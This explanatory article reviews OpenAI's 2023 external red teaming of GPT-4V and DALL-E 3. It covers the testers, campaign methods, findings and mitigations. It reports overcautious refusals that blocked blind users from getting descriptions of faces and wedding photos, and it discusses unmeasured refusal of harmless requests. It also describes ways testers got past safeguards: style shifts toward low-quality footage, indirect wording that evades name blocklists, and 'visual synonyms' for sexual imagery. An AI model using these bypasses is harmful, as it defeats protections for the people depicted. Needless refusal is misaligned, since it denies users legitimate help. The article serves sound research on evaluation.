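# External red teaming of GPT-4V and DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's 2023 system cards

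## Who tested GPT-4V and DALL-E 3 from outside OpenAI, and how?

GPT-4V ("GPT-4 with vision") and DALL-E 3 are AI systems that OpenAI released in the autumn of 2023. GPT-4V accepts images as well as text and produces text, so a user can photograph a restaurant menu and ask what is on it. DALL-E 3 makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI built it into its chatbot, ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 rewrites a user's request into a fuller description before DALL-E 3 receives it, a step OpenAI calls prompt transformation.

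OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* on 25 September 2023 and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* on 3 October 2023. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system's risks, the tests it went through and the safeguards, usually called mitigations, in place at release. OpenAI trained some mitigations into the models, such as declining certain requests, and placed others around them, such as filters and lists of blocked words. GPT-4V finished training in 2022, and OpenAI began giving early access to it in March 2023, six months before publishing its card. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI gives no starting date and says only that red teaming took place at various points in development.

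### Experts, early users and OpenAI's own measurements

Both system cards draw on outside experts, early users and OpenAI's own measurements, often within a page of each other, and summaries tend not to distinguish the three.

The outside experts did external red teaming, in which people from outside the company try to bring out harmful or faulty behaviour. The phrase comes from cybersecurity but has a wider meaning in AI. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, OpenAI also counts ordinary, well-meant requests that happen to produce harmful answers. The term is so loose that OpenAI said in 2023 it was looking for clearer wording, partly to avoid giving "false assurances".

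Alpha users, a separate group, used the systems for their own purposes before release, and OpenAI studied what they did. GPT-4V had more than a thousand alpha users over three months. OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August 2023 to see how people used the model to identify strangers, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). It also worked with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, on a pilot that began in March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users and had grown to 16,000 by September. OpenAI calls these users "testers" too. DALL-E 3's early users were a small number of people on ChatGPT and some trusted users on the chat platform Discord, and OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from its alpha trial.

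Internal evaluations are repeatable tests that OpenAI built and scored itself. Many of those for GPT-4V measure a refusal rate, the share of a set of disallowed requests that the system declines. Others measure how accurately the model picks one answer out of five. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts through the system and used automatic classifiers to score either the rewritten prompt or the finished image. Any refusal rate in either card is therefore OpenAI's own measurement. For the GPT-4V card, OpenAI asked outside experts to assess the system "qualitatively" and reported what they noticed, with examples.

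OpenAI ran both internal and external red teaming on DALL-E 3, and the system card's wording doesn't show whether the "red teamers" credited with a finding were employees. In the GPT-4V card, the equivalent findings are under the heading "External Red Teaming", so it is clearer that outside testers made them.

### The people

OpenAI thanks 25 people by name in the GPT-4V card and 16 in the DALL-E 3 card. Seven people are on both lists (Gerardo Adesso, Ethan Fecht, Matthew Groh, Lauren Kahn, Hannah Rose Kirk, Maureen Robinson and Jianlong Zhu), so there are 34 individuals in all. OpenAI lists only their names, without employers or fields. It describes the people who tested GPT-4V's medical advice as medically trained, but does not say which of the 25 they were.

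Other publications give the backgrounds of some of the testers. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article about the earlier testing of GPT-4, profiles three people who later appear in the GPT-4V card. Kahn was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, where she studied how AI in military systems changes the risk of escalation. Paul Röttger was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute working on the automatic detection of online hate speech. Aviv Ovadya, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worked on the effects of AI on society and democracy. Two other publications describe people on the DALL-E 3 list. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Evan Selinger* page identifies Selinger as a professor of philosophy there, and UX Magazine's *Yennie Jun* biography describes Jun as a machine learning engineer interested in probing language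 and image models for harm to users.

Five people are a small sample of the 34, but they suggest that OpenAI looked well beyond computer science. OpenAI does not disclose who tested what, so matching Röttger, for example, to the part of the GPT-4V card about hateful content would be a guess.

In early 2023, these testers told the press about their work on the text-only form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had hired about 50 academics and experts to test the year before. Kahn told Murgia that when she looked into cyberattacks on military systems, she had not expected such a detailed how-to, and that the answers became considerably safer over the months of testing. Röttger told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that he worried nobody could easily predict how people would use such models. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Ovadya said that traditional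 red teaming mostly protects the system under test, whereas GPT-4 could affect public institutions and trust far outside it. He wanted testing to go further.

In February 2024, Selinger spoke to WBUR for *AI red teams see the internet's worst so we don't have to* (2024). The piece covered how gruelling and even traumatic red teaming can be, and some red teamers' wish for more support. This is evidence about the job in general rather than a complaint about DALL-E 3.

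Both cards state beside the testers' names that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. The 34 people named tested early versions and informed the company's risk assessment, but neither card records whether any of them thought the systems were ready for release.

### How a campaign runs

The fullest description of the method is a white paper from November 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It describes how the company designs what it calls a campaign, meaning a bounded effort to test one system or one area of concern. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) credits the white paper's first author, Lama Ahmad, as red teaming lead for GPT-4V. However, the white paper is a general account of several years of practice, not a record of the GPT-4V and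 DALL-E 3 campaigns, and either one may have departed from it.

A red teaming campaign starts with choosing what to test. Staff draw up threat models, which are structured guesses about what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who could cause it. Internal teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know what the model is likely to do well. These priorities then guide who is recruited. Ahmad and colleagues list profession, education, gender, age, location and language among the things to vary, and write that for DALL-E 3 the most relevant experience concerned misleading images and bias in how the model depicts people. Once recruited, the outside testers can sharpen or widen the areas of testing.

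OpenAI then decides which version of the system the testers will see, which limits what they can find. Testing a model without safeguards shows its underlying capabilities, but the model is harder to use and the company learns little about how the finished product will behave. When some safeguards are in place, testers can look for ways around them. They can test the whole system as the public uses it only after it has been released.

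The testers also need an interface, instructions and a format for their results. An API (an interface for programs) lets them run many prompts automatically, while the consumer product is closer to what ordinary users experience. The instructions may let testers explore freely or limit them to set topics. Each tester writes up the findings, typically as pairs of prompt and output, with a category, a risk rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then sort these examples, decide which ones break an existing policy and which need a new one, and turn some into automatic tests.

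GPT-4V's red teamers concentrated on what image input added to GPT-4. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI reports on six areas: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences (conclusions about a person or place that the image and text do not support), disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses tied to the way a user presents images. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI considered risks from biological, chemical and other weapons, misinformation, sexual imagery, and bias in representation, among others. It set aside self-replication and the use of outside tools because it judged that an image generator does not change those risks much.

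The DALL-E 3 testers tested the model through both the API and ChatGPT. These sometimes had different safeguards, so the same request could produce different results. All the examples in OpenAI's discussion of risks come from ChatGPT and may therefore leave out weaknesses that appeared only through the API.

### The Red Teaming Network

Readers of the GPT-4V card could easily conclude that its testers belonged to the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, because OpenAI cites the Network's web page at the very sentence that introduces the outside experts. The dates make this unlikely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023) reported the announcement on 19 September 2023, six days before the GPT-4V card and two weeks before the DALL-E 3 card. Applications stayed open until 1 December. (The card's reference list dates the Network page to 2022, which looks like a slip.)

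It is fairly safe to infer that OpenAI recruited the 34 testers before the call, by some other route. They tested the models "at early stages of development", and at least three of them had already worked on GPT-4. In the call, OpenAI contrasts the new Network with its earlier practice of one-off engagements before major releases.

The Network's public terms show how OpenAI wanted to organise such work from then on. Members are paid for the projects they join, which may take as little as five to ten hours a year. They work under a non-disclosure agreement, and their involvement may stay confidential indefinitely, but they can still publish their own research. OpenAI picks the members for each project, and its criteria include having no conflicts of interest. It describes the Network as a complement to third-party audits, in which an outsider checks a company against rules the company did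 not write.

None of this shows what terms the GPT-4V and DALL-E 3 testers agreed to. The nearest evidence is again from GPT-4. Murgia found that the experts who tested it each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI may have changed those terms for the next two systems.

### What the cards leave out, and whether the testers were independent

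Neither card gives the testers' hours, pay, instructions or full findings, or the exact versions they used, beyond a rough division into "early" and "launch". The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues lists what a developer might choose to disclose: which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and focus areas, and selected examples that influenced decisions. Of these, the 2023 cards cover the categories and examples well and the rest poorly.

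These omissions matter because Ahmad and colleagues claim in the same paper that external red teaming strengthens trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But OpenAI chose the scope and the people, supplied the models and wrote the reports. It limited its account of the GPT-4V work to areas where it found the feedback "especially useful", and gave only "a few illustrative examples" for each risk in the DALL-E 3 card. Without the full findings, no outsider can check the selection. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) ask who gets to define problematic behaviour in the first place. Under the white paper's procedure, OpenAI does, when its staff compare the testers' examples with company policy. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. It is also unclear whether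 the White House commitments of July 2023 covered GPT-4V or DALL-E 3, since OpenAI recalls a joint pledge "last July" to invest in red teaming in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) but names no systems.

The best reply is that OpenAI claims less for red teaming than the line about conflicts of interest suggests. Ahmad and colleagues say red teaming is no panacea because its findings go out of date as a system changes, it is expensive, and it can harm the people who do it. They also identify a conflict of interest for testers, since early access to a model gives researchers an advantage over their competitors. OpenAI had already told NIST that red teaming alone cannot measure how likely or severe a harmful output is, because it favors breadth over depth. In the DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI says it offers no comprehensive assessment of the risks or of whether the safeguards had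 dealt with them.

These admissions make the method easier to defend as a way of finding faults, because a fault that a tester can reproduce is real, whoever paid for the search. They do much less to support the claim that the testing was independent. The white paper comes close to conceding this in its conclusion, which says that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. The GPT-4V card has something like a threshold, a 100% refusal rate on one set of disallowed requests turned into screenshots, but OpenAI describes it as an "internal target".

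## What did testing find in GPT-4V, and what did OpenAI change?

The outside experts found faults in all six areas that OpenAI reports, but OpenAI attributes new refusals to the findings in only two: inferences about people and, in part, hateful content. It responded to the findings on science, medicine and disinformation by warning people not to rely on the model, and it promised later work on a weakness in how the model compares images. OpenAI reports the best-known safeguard, GPT-4V's refusal to say who is in a photo, as the result of its own tests, not the red teaming.

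### Science and medicine

The science experts showed GPT-4V diagrams and specialised images from research papers. The model could take in a lot of detail, and in some cases it understood recent research well enough to criticise a claimed discovery. But it sometimes merged labels that were close together, such as "multipotent hematopoietic stem cell" (a cell that can develop into several kinds of blood cell) and "self-renewing division" in one diagram. It also missed letters and mathematical symbols, misread positions and colours, and stated factual errors in an authoritative tone.

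These skills could in principle help someone make dangerous chemicals. The model answered some questions of that kind, but made mistakes. It also misidentified drugs from drawings of their molecules, though it occasionally identified a poisonous mushroom correctly. OpenAI concluded that the errors limited the model's use for such purposes, and that nobody should use it for high-risk tasks like identifying dangerous compounds or foods. That was a fair description of the 2023 model, but errors are a poor safeguard because they become less common as models improve.

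Medically trained testers posed as both patients seeking advice and professionals. They found that GPT-4V could answer a question about a medical image correctly one time and wrongly another. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left, and a mistake can put a disease on the wrong side of the body.

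Single demonstrations don't reveal this kind of inconsistency. In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft gave an early version of the model a range of medical images. It recognised a common foot fracture and explained why some wisdom teeth might need to come out. The researchers chose their examples to show what the model might be capable of, and they warned that it might not perform as well on other samples.

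OpenAI responded to the medical findings by warning that it did not consider this version of GPT-4V fit to perform any medical function or to replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. It did not announce that the model would refuse medical questions, although it had seen alpha users ask about diagnoses, treatments and medication. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), more mildly discourages "higher risk use cases without proper verification".

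Be My Eyes gave its blind and low-vision users more specific warnings, telling them not to rely on its GPT-4V tool, Be My AI, to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. An early user had reported that the model "very confidently" described a menu item that wasn't there, much the same fault that the experts saw with scientific diagrams. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) warned that such errors would continue after the wider release, and the organisation kept its human volunteers available for anyone who wanted to check an answer.

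### Disinformation, hate symbols and the order of images

GPT-4V could write persuasive text tailored to a particular picture. OpenAI cites earlier research in which people were more likely to believe a statement, true or false, when they saw it next to an image. The testers also tried using the model to detect false information in images. Its results were inconsistent, and may have depended on how well known and how recent the false claim was. OpenAI said that it hadn't trained GPT-4V for this and that nobody should use it to check whether something is true. It named no new safeguard against the risk of tailored text, and said a proper assessment of that risk would have to consider who was publishing the material, how it spread, and whether the images carried watermarks.

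Testers found that GPT-4V lacked some knowledge about hate symbols and did not consistently refuse to produce hateful content. When shown a Templar Cross, it gave the symbol's historical meaning but did not mention that hate groups in the United States have adopted it. It usually declined when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hateful figures or groups.

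OpenAI added refusals for some "obviously harmful" outputs of this kind, but said they did not cover everything and called the problem dynamic. The refusals address the songs and poems, but they don't help a person who photographs an unfamiliar symbol and wants to know what it means today.

The last area, which OpenAI calls visual vulnerabilities, concerns how users present images. Testers showed GPT-4V state flags and asked which state to move to. The model favoured whichever flag came first, so its recommendation changed when they reversed the order. The same weakness could distort any comparison between pictures. OpenAI offered no fix, but said it expected to discover many more such weaknesses once the public was using the model and would work on them in future versions.

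### From a red-team example to a trained refusal

In early versions of GPT-4V, testers often brought out stereotypes by asking the model to choose between options and explain its choice. Open-ended questions had a similar effect. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on body weight and body positivity. OpenAI calls such responses ungrounded inferences.

OpenAI reports that its red teaming campaigns produced examples of requests for ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that a photo can't support, such as their personality type. People at OpenAI reviewed the examples and added them to the data for post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training. GPT-4V learned to refuse such requests briefly, and in OpenAI's own test afterwards it refused 100% of them.

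External testers probably supplied some of the training examples, since they reported exactly this fault, but how many is unknown. OpenAI attributes the examples to "our red teaming campaigns" without saying whether those were all external, and it also ran internal experiments to stress-test the system. The later white paper by Ahmad and colleagues does not resolve this uncertainty, because its worked examples of turning red-team findings into evaluations come from other models.

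OpenAI also does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from the training examples. If they overlapped, the 100% would show mainly that the model had learned those particular cases.

The experts looked at unfounded conclusions about both people and places, but the new refusals apply only to people. OpenAI made these refusals deliberately broad. It called them "a conservative approach" and hoped that later versions could answer questions about people where the risk was low.

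OpenAI built its training against illicit requests from written requests it already had, and does not credit the outside experts with any part of this work. It asked GPT-4 to pick out the most harmful phrases, replaced them with images from the web, and had human reviewers remove the poor results. The aim was to teach GPT-4V to recognise requests whose words and image are harmless separately but harmful together. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

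### Identifying people in photos

OpenAI internally tested whether GPT-4V could identify people in four groups: celebrities, public servants and politicians, semi-private individuals, and private individuals. It took pictures of the first two groups from public datasets, including one of members of Congress, and used pictures of employees for the other two. OpenAI reports that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and lower its accuracy to 0%.

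A model that could not recognise anyone would still score about 20% if it guessed at random among the five options, so an accuracy of 0% suggests that the model declined to choose.

Yang and colleagues showed that the early version of GPT-4V they tested could identify public figures. When they gave it a collage of eight celebrities with the instruction "Describe the image", it named all eight correctly. It also recognised the US president at a summit held after its training.

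In July 2023 Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times, in an article that the Deccan Herald republished, that the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other people who worked there. So the model may have recognised few of the employees in OpenAI's test even before OpenAI tried to stop it from identifying people.

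Agarwal also said that the model might give the wrong name to someone who is only slightly famous. OpenAI worried that it would make inappropriate statements about people's gender or emotional state. Facial recognition also posed a legal problem, because Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint. OpenAI was considering letting well-known people opt out of recognition, as Google did with its celebrity tool.

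Other companies had similar safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Google's chatbot Bard deleted uploaded pictures of people, and Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred them.

Separately from identity, OpenAI tested how accurately GPT-4V recognised race, gender and age, and found similar accuracy across demographic groups. It still made the model refuse most requests to identify these traits, reasoning that a tool that is equally accurate for everyone can do harm depending on where people use it.

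OpenAI restricted GPT-4V less in identifying places than in identifying people. It reported that, in tests on public datasets, the model generally could not locate a photo more precisely than the city, which made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact location with the model alone. But the early version that Yang and colleagues tested named a particular statue in Times Square and the inside of Trump Tower, so a recognisable landmark could reveal the exact spot. OpenAI acknowledged the privacy concern, but its list of refusals covers identity, sensitive traits and ungrounded inferences, and leaves out location.

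### The dispute over describing faces

The restrictions on faces were a problem for blind users, who wanted to know what people looked like. *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (Buckley, 2024) is the text of a speech that Buckley, then chief executive of Be My Eyes, gave to a convention of blind people in July 2023. He had just photographed a man on stage, and the system had blurred the man's face. Buckley asked how people were supposed to use such a tool for social media or family holiday cards, and suggested that they might have to lobby regulators. Jonathan Mosen, a blind early user in New Zealand who had lost access to descriptions of faces, told the New York Times that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

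By mid-September the Be My Eyes app was blocking many photos completely. In the comments under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page for blind users of Apple devices, people reported a message that the app had detected a face or a person. The blocking was inconsistent, and some photos of people still got through. One user couldn't get a description of a funnel cake because she was holding it in the picture, and another, who had just got married, couldn't get descriptions of his wedding photos.

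On 18 September, Be My Eyes responded in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It attributed the blurring to OpenAI's system and to "legitimate privacy considerations", and said it shared its users' frustration. It mainly argued that identifying people, which it agreed raised complicated legal questions, was different from basic description. A blind person who wants to check their own appearance or enjoy a family photo doesn't need the software to name anyone.

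The distinction is sound, but the model's output did not always reflect it. David Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, an organisation for people with sight loss, recalled that the app had once given him someone's name without his asking. He also sympathised with the users' anger. He said the app began describing faces again the morning after the statement. Users on AppleVis reported the same on 19 September, and the newly married man wrote on 23 September that the app was now describing his photos. When Redmond asked Buckley what had changed, Buckley confirmed only that the feature was currently working.

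OpenAI's system card, published on 25 September, presented the solution as work in progress. OpenAI was "designing mitigations and processes" so that Be My Eyes could describe faces and people without naming them. It hoped one day to let blind people identify others as sighted people do, if it could address the concerns about privacy and bias. Its launch announcement that day described measures to "significantly limit" what ChatGPT would say about people. OpenAI left open whether visually impaired users should get special treatment as a matter of principle, and included this among the questions it wanted the public's views on.

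### What the refusal rates leave out

OpenAI's remaining high refusal rate is 100%, for disallowed requests turned into screenshots to test whether an image could get them past its safeguards. This rate is for GPT-4V together with OpenAI's refusal system. Software reads the words in an uploaded image, and a moderation system scores them.

OpenAI also scored the style of the refusals, and counted only concise ones as correct. After extra training, the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference in OpenAI's test, but only 50% of those refusals had the correct style, up from 7.5%. For illicit advice, the share with the correct style rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

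OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these results, but the percentages suggest that some of the tests were small. For illicit advice, 97.2%, 72.2% and 44.4% are what 35, 26 and 16 out of 36 would give. For ungrounded inferences, 7.5% and 50% match 3 and 20 out of 40. Larger tests can produce the same percentages, so this is only a clue. If there were just 40 prompts, a perfect score would be weak evidence against rare failures, because a model that gave a forbidden answer 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of refusing all 40.

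A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not report how often GPT-4V refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be useless but would score 100% on every refusal test. OpenAI did acknowledge that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect", and the complaints from blind users show how overly broad restrictions affected them.

Researchers can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. In 2023, Röttger, one of the GPT-4V testers, led the development of XSTest, a set of 250 prompts that look unsafe but are not. *SafeCoT* (2025) lists it among several tests for such refusals. *MOSSBench* (2024) tested image models on pictures with alarming but harmless details, such as a gun shop marked on a map or a model dinosaur at a zoo, and found that the models frequently refused to help.

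## What did testing find in DALL-E 3, and what did OpenAI change?

Red teamers used DALL-E 3 to make realistic pictures of events that never happened, and got it to depict famous people without naming them. OpenAI added several safeguards against images of public figures, but responded to the invented events mostly by researching how to detect generated images. It says its main change on bias came from the alpha trial, and its figures for sexual imagery come from internal tests. Outside experts probably made the findings credited to "red teamers", though the term may also include OpenAI staff in this system card.

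### The path of a request

OpenAI's first safeguard was to remove the most explicit sexual and violent images, and some hate symbols, from DALL-E 3's training data. It had done much the same for DALL-E 2, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an unwelcome side effect. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in the image captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. A model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men when prompted for a chief executive. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters were biased.

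OpenAI loosened the broad filters on DALL-E 3's training data and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This kept more pictures of women in the data, but presumably also more borderline pictures, which left more for the later safeguards to catch.

If a user asked for a painting of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey, one of OpenAI's own test requests, ChatGPT could refuse, as it already did with some sensitive subjects. Input classifiers, models that check text, scanned the conversation and triggered a refusal if they found a breach of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also used blocklists to catch particular words, which it had compiled from its work on DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and the results from early users.

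If the request passed these checks, ChatGPT rewrote it. This prompt transformation removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and added details about any people in the scene. In OpenAI's example, LeBron James became "a professional basketball player", so DALL-E 3 never received his name. The early version sometimes produced a recognisable celebrity anyway, which OpenAI illustrates with the same example. As a last safeguard, output classifiers examined the finished image and could block it before the user saw it.

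The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described the rewriting as a stealth moderation system, because ChatGPT could alter a request that seemed to break the rules unintentionally instead of refusing it. The same outlet published what appeared to be ChatGPT's instructions in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI had not confirmed them, but different accounts returned the same text. The instructions told ChatGPT to silently replace names, even misspelled ones, and to avoid revealing titles, so that a president became a "politician".

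### Misleading images and "propaganda"

DALL-E 3 already refused many requests for photorealistic images that could mislead people, and some of the images it did produce were unconvincing. OpenAI reports that red teamers got around both the refusals and the lack of realism by asking for particular changes of style. Its example shows a similar scene as a clear photo and in the style of low-quality footage. The low quality probably helps because viewers expect such footage to lack detail, so they overlook the model's mistakes.

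The red teamers used the same technique to make realistic images of fictitious events, including political ones. Because DALL-E 3 was better than earlier systems at putting text into pictures, they also tried to forge official documents. The results were rarely convincing, and they concluded that other software did this better. The launch version refused a request for a birth certificate, the example OpenAI gave.

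OpenAI named no new safeguard against invented events or the change of style. It had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 for misinformation over the previous year, but accepted that more realistic images could change this. It was developing ways to flag photorealistic images for review and to detect DALL-E 3 images, and was exploring partnerships with platforms where images spread.

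The detection tool was the most advanced of these. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, it was over 99% accurate on unmodified images in early internal tests, and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI did not report how often the tool mistook a real photo for a generated one, and warned that it could show only that an image probably came from DALL-E. At launch the tool was internal, so the public could not use it to check suspicious pictures.

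The word "propaganda" comes from OpenAI's product page, *About DALL·E 3*, where the company credits red teamers with helping its work "in areas like propaganda and misinformation". In the system card, OpenAI refers to misinformation and disinformation instead. The difference matters a little because propaganda can persuade people even when it is obviously artificial, like a poster, whereas the findings OpenAI reports are about whether a picture could pass as real.

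### Public figures and living artists

Red teamers obtained pictures of well-known people by using words that suggested who they were, which a blocklist of names cannot stop. A similar problem appeared in ordinary use during the alpha trial. OpenAI found public figures in about 3,500 images, less than 2.6% of those it analysed, and some of these images were generated even though nobody had asked for the person by name.

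OpenAI says this matched the red teamers' results, but presents its new safeguards as a response to the alpha trial. It added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist and an output classifier for public figures. The classifier addresses the red teamers' finding most directly because it checks the image regardless of how the user worded the request.

OpenAI then ran two internal tests of 500 prompts each. GPT-4 wrote the prompts for the first test, all of which requested public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

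OpenAI's result of zero public figures in 500 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or one request in 170. If each prompt independently has a probability p of producing a public figure, the chance of seeing none in 500 attempts is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The real limit may be higher, because one model wrote all the prompts and they may have been similar. OpenAI could also have missed some public figures when counting. It used GPT-4 with vision to name the faces, a task it had trained the public version to refuse, and had humans review the labels.

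For the second test, OpenAI took 500 real requests from the alpha trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures. The launch version gave these results:

| Outcome | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| An image with a public figure | about 0.7% |
| An image without a public figure | the remaining 36.5% or so |

The image component stopped about 44% of the requests that ChatGPT had let through. Of the requests that produced an image, nearly 2% resulted in one showing a public figure. Some of the refused requests may have been harmless, since people in the alpha trial often had not clearly asked for a public figure, but OpenAI does not estimate how many.

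The Decoder reported that the safeguards had reduced such images to 0.7% "in alpha testing", but OpenAI ran this test itself on the launch version, using requests from alpha users. It published no result for the early version on the same requests, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Willison noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that OpenAI's policy on public figures was much more permissive for DALL-E 3's successor.

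For its rule on artists, OpenAI cites concerns in the creative community about images that imitate an artist's work, and credits no tester. It made the system refuse requests for the style of a living artist, and said it would keep a blocklist of living artists' names. The instructions published by The Decoder also covered dead artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, such as Picasso. ChatGPT was supposed to say that it couldn't reference the artist, and then describe the style with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and a medium. If the instructions are genuine, some users received an approximation of the style in cases where the card describes a refusal.

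### Sexual imagery

OpenAI uses the term "racy content" for images that could contain nudity or sexual content. It reports that adversarial testing showed that early versions of DALL-E 3 were vulnerable to "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like what the user is not allowed to request. OpenAI doesn't say who did the testing. The weakness was already known, as Ahmad and colleagues credit red teamers with finding it in "DALL-E systems" and cite the DALL-E 2 system card. According to OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), a summary of a talk by Ahmad, red teaming findings often lead to changes in the model, keyword blocklists or new policies. A blocklist is a weak defense against visual synonyms because users can look for other harmless words.

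The alpha trial turned up more cases, such as nudity in a medical setting. OpenAI's launch announcement thanked early users and expert red teamers together for finding gaps in its handling of sexual imagery, so the announcement alone doesn't show which group found which gaps.

OpenAI's main new safeguard was an output classifier that checked every image. It combined CLIP, an existing model that turns a picture into numbers describing its content, with a small additional model that gave the picture a safety score. Correctly labelled training images were hard to get. OpenAI first labelled each image by whether its prompt looked unsafe, but an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture, so it then used a Microsoft image-checking service to correct the labels. The service's yes-or-no decisions were unreliable, so OpenAI had a sample of 1,024 images checked by hand and used the results to choose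 a better cut-off for the service's scores.

The classifier also missed images in which only a small part was offensive. To train it to catch these, OpenAI took harmless images and pasted a racy picture over 20% of each. It made a second set by pasting harmless pictures into the same places, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to flag every image with a pasted patch. On 64 difficult images, many of them with small offensive areas, the original classifier caught one. The final version caught 41, and 50 when it examined three sections of each image instead of only the centre.

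OpenAI also scored the classifier on four larger datasets using AUC (area under the curve). This is the percentage chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen racy image a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The classifier's score rose from 98.4 to 98.8 on a set labelled "redteam2" and from 63.7 to 85.1 on the alpha data.

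The classifier did well on the red-team images from the start but much worse on the alpha images. The red teamers may have produced more blatant pictures, but OpenAI does not describe the set or say who made it. A developer that looked only at the red-team score would have thought the problem was almost solved.

The improvements also reduced false alarms. On another test set, the classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless images, down from 22.3%. That rate would still be noticeable if ordinary requests resembled the test set.

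The early version also sometimes produced suggestive images that users hadn't asked for, particularly of women. In a published example described by The Decoder, a request for a person enjoying a picnic produced an image of an almost naked, muscular man, while the launch version focused on the food.

OpenAI dealt with this by using the classifier to steer the model as well as to block images. DALL-E 3 was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When the classifier detected a racy image, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier's score to steer the steps away from a similar result.

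OpenAI says the rate of unintended or borderline racy images "dropped to 0.7%" on a set of prompts designed to provoke them. It doesn't give the earlier rate or the number of prompts, so readers can't tell how large the drop was. The 0.7% rate for public figures came from a different test.

### Bias in how the model showed people

In the alpha trial, the people in the model's images were mostly white, young and female, and the images tended to reflect a Western point of view. OpenAI then had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people when a request didn't describe them. After the change, a request for a portrait of a veterinarian produced a wider range of people.

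In the card, OpenAI credits this change to the alpha trial and reports no finding on bias from red teamers. On its product page, however, OpenAI says it improved performance on "harmful biases" in partnership with red teamers. Ahmad and colleagues note that OpenAI wanted testers with experience of bias, but no published finding shows what those testers contributed.

Rewriting prompts had side effects. Early on, ChatGPT sometimes added people to scenes that didn't need them. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a Filipino man and a white woman to a kingdom of potatoes. Adding one word could also change more of the image than intended. When ChatGPT described an elderly man in a park as Japanese, the park changed too.

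OpenAI compared six versions of the prompt rewriting, scoring each on how closely it followed the company's idea of good behaviour. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Improving ChatGPT's standing instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and on top of that, adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised it to as high as 77.1.

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. These reasons are sensible because people wait for each picture, and a second round of rewriting might have added more unwanted details. Still, the released version improved the score by 3.2 points out of a possible 16.3, and readers who see only the veterinarian example would not know that OpenAI had tested stronger options.

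The model tended to give people conventionally attractive bodies and faces, and it often represented blindness and deafness with coverings over the eyes or ears. The card describes no specific safeguard for either of these related faults.

### Weapons

Red teamers also tried to obtain diagrams and visual instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reports that they found minimal risk because the images contained scientific errors in every field tested, the system refused some requests, and building such a weapon also requires materials and equipment that are hard to get.

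### How testers' prompts became automated tests

A year after the system card, Ahmad and colleagues reported that OpenAI had used red teamers' prompts as "seeds" for automated evaluations of DALL-E 3. OpenAI does not mention this in the system card, where it names the alpha trial and synthetic data from GPT-4 as the two main sources of prompts for its internal evaluations.

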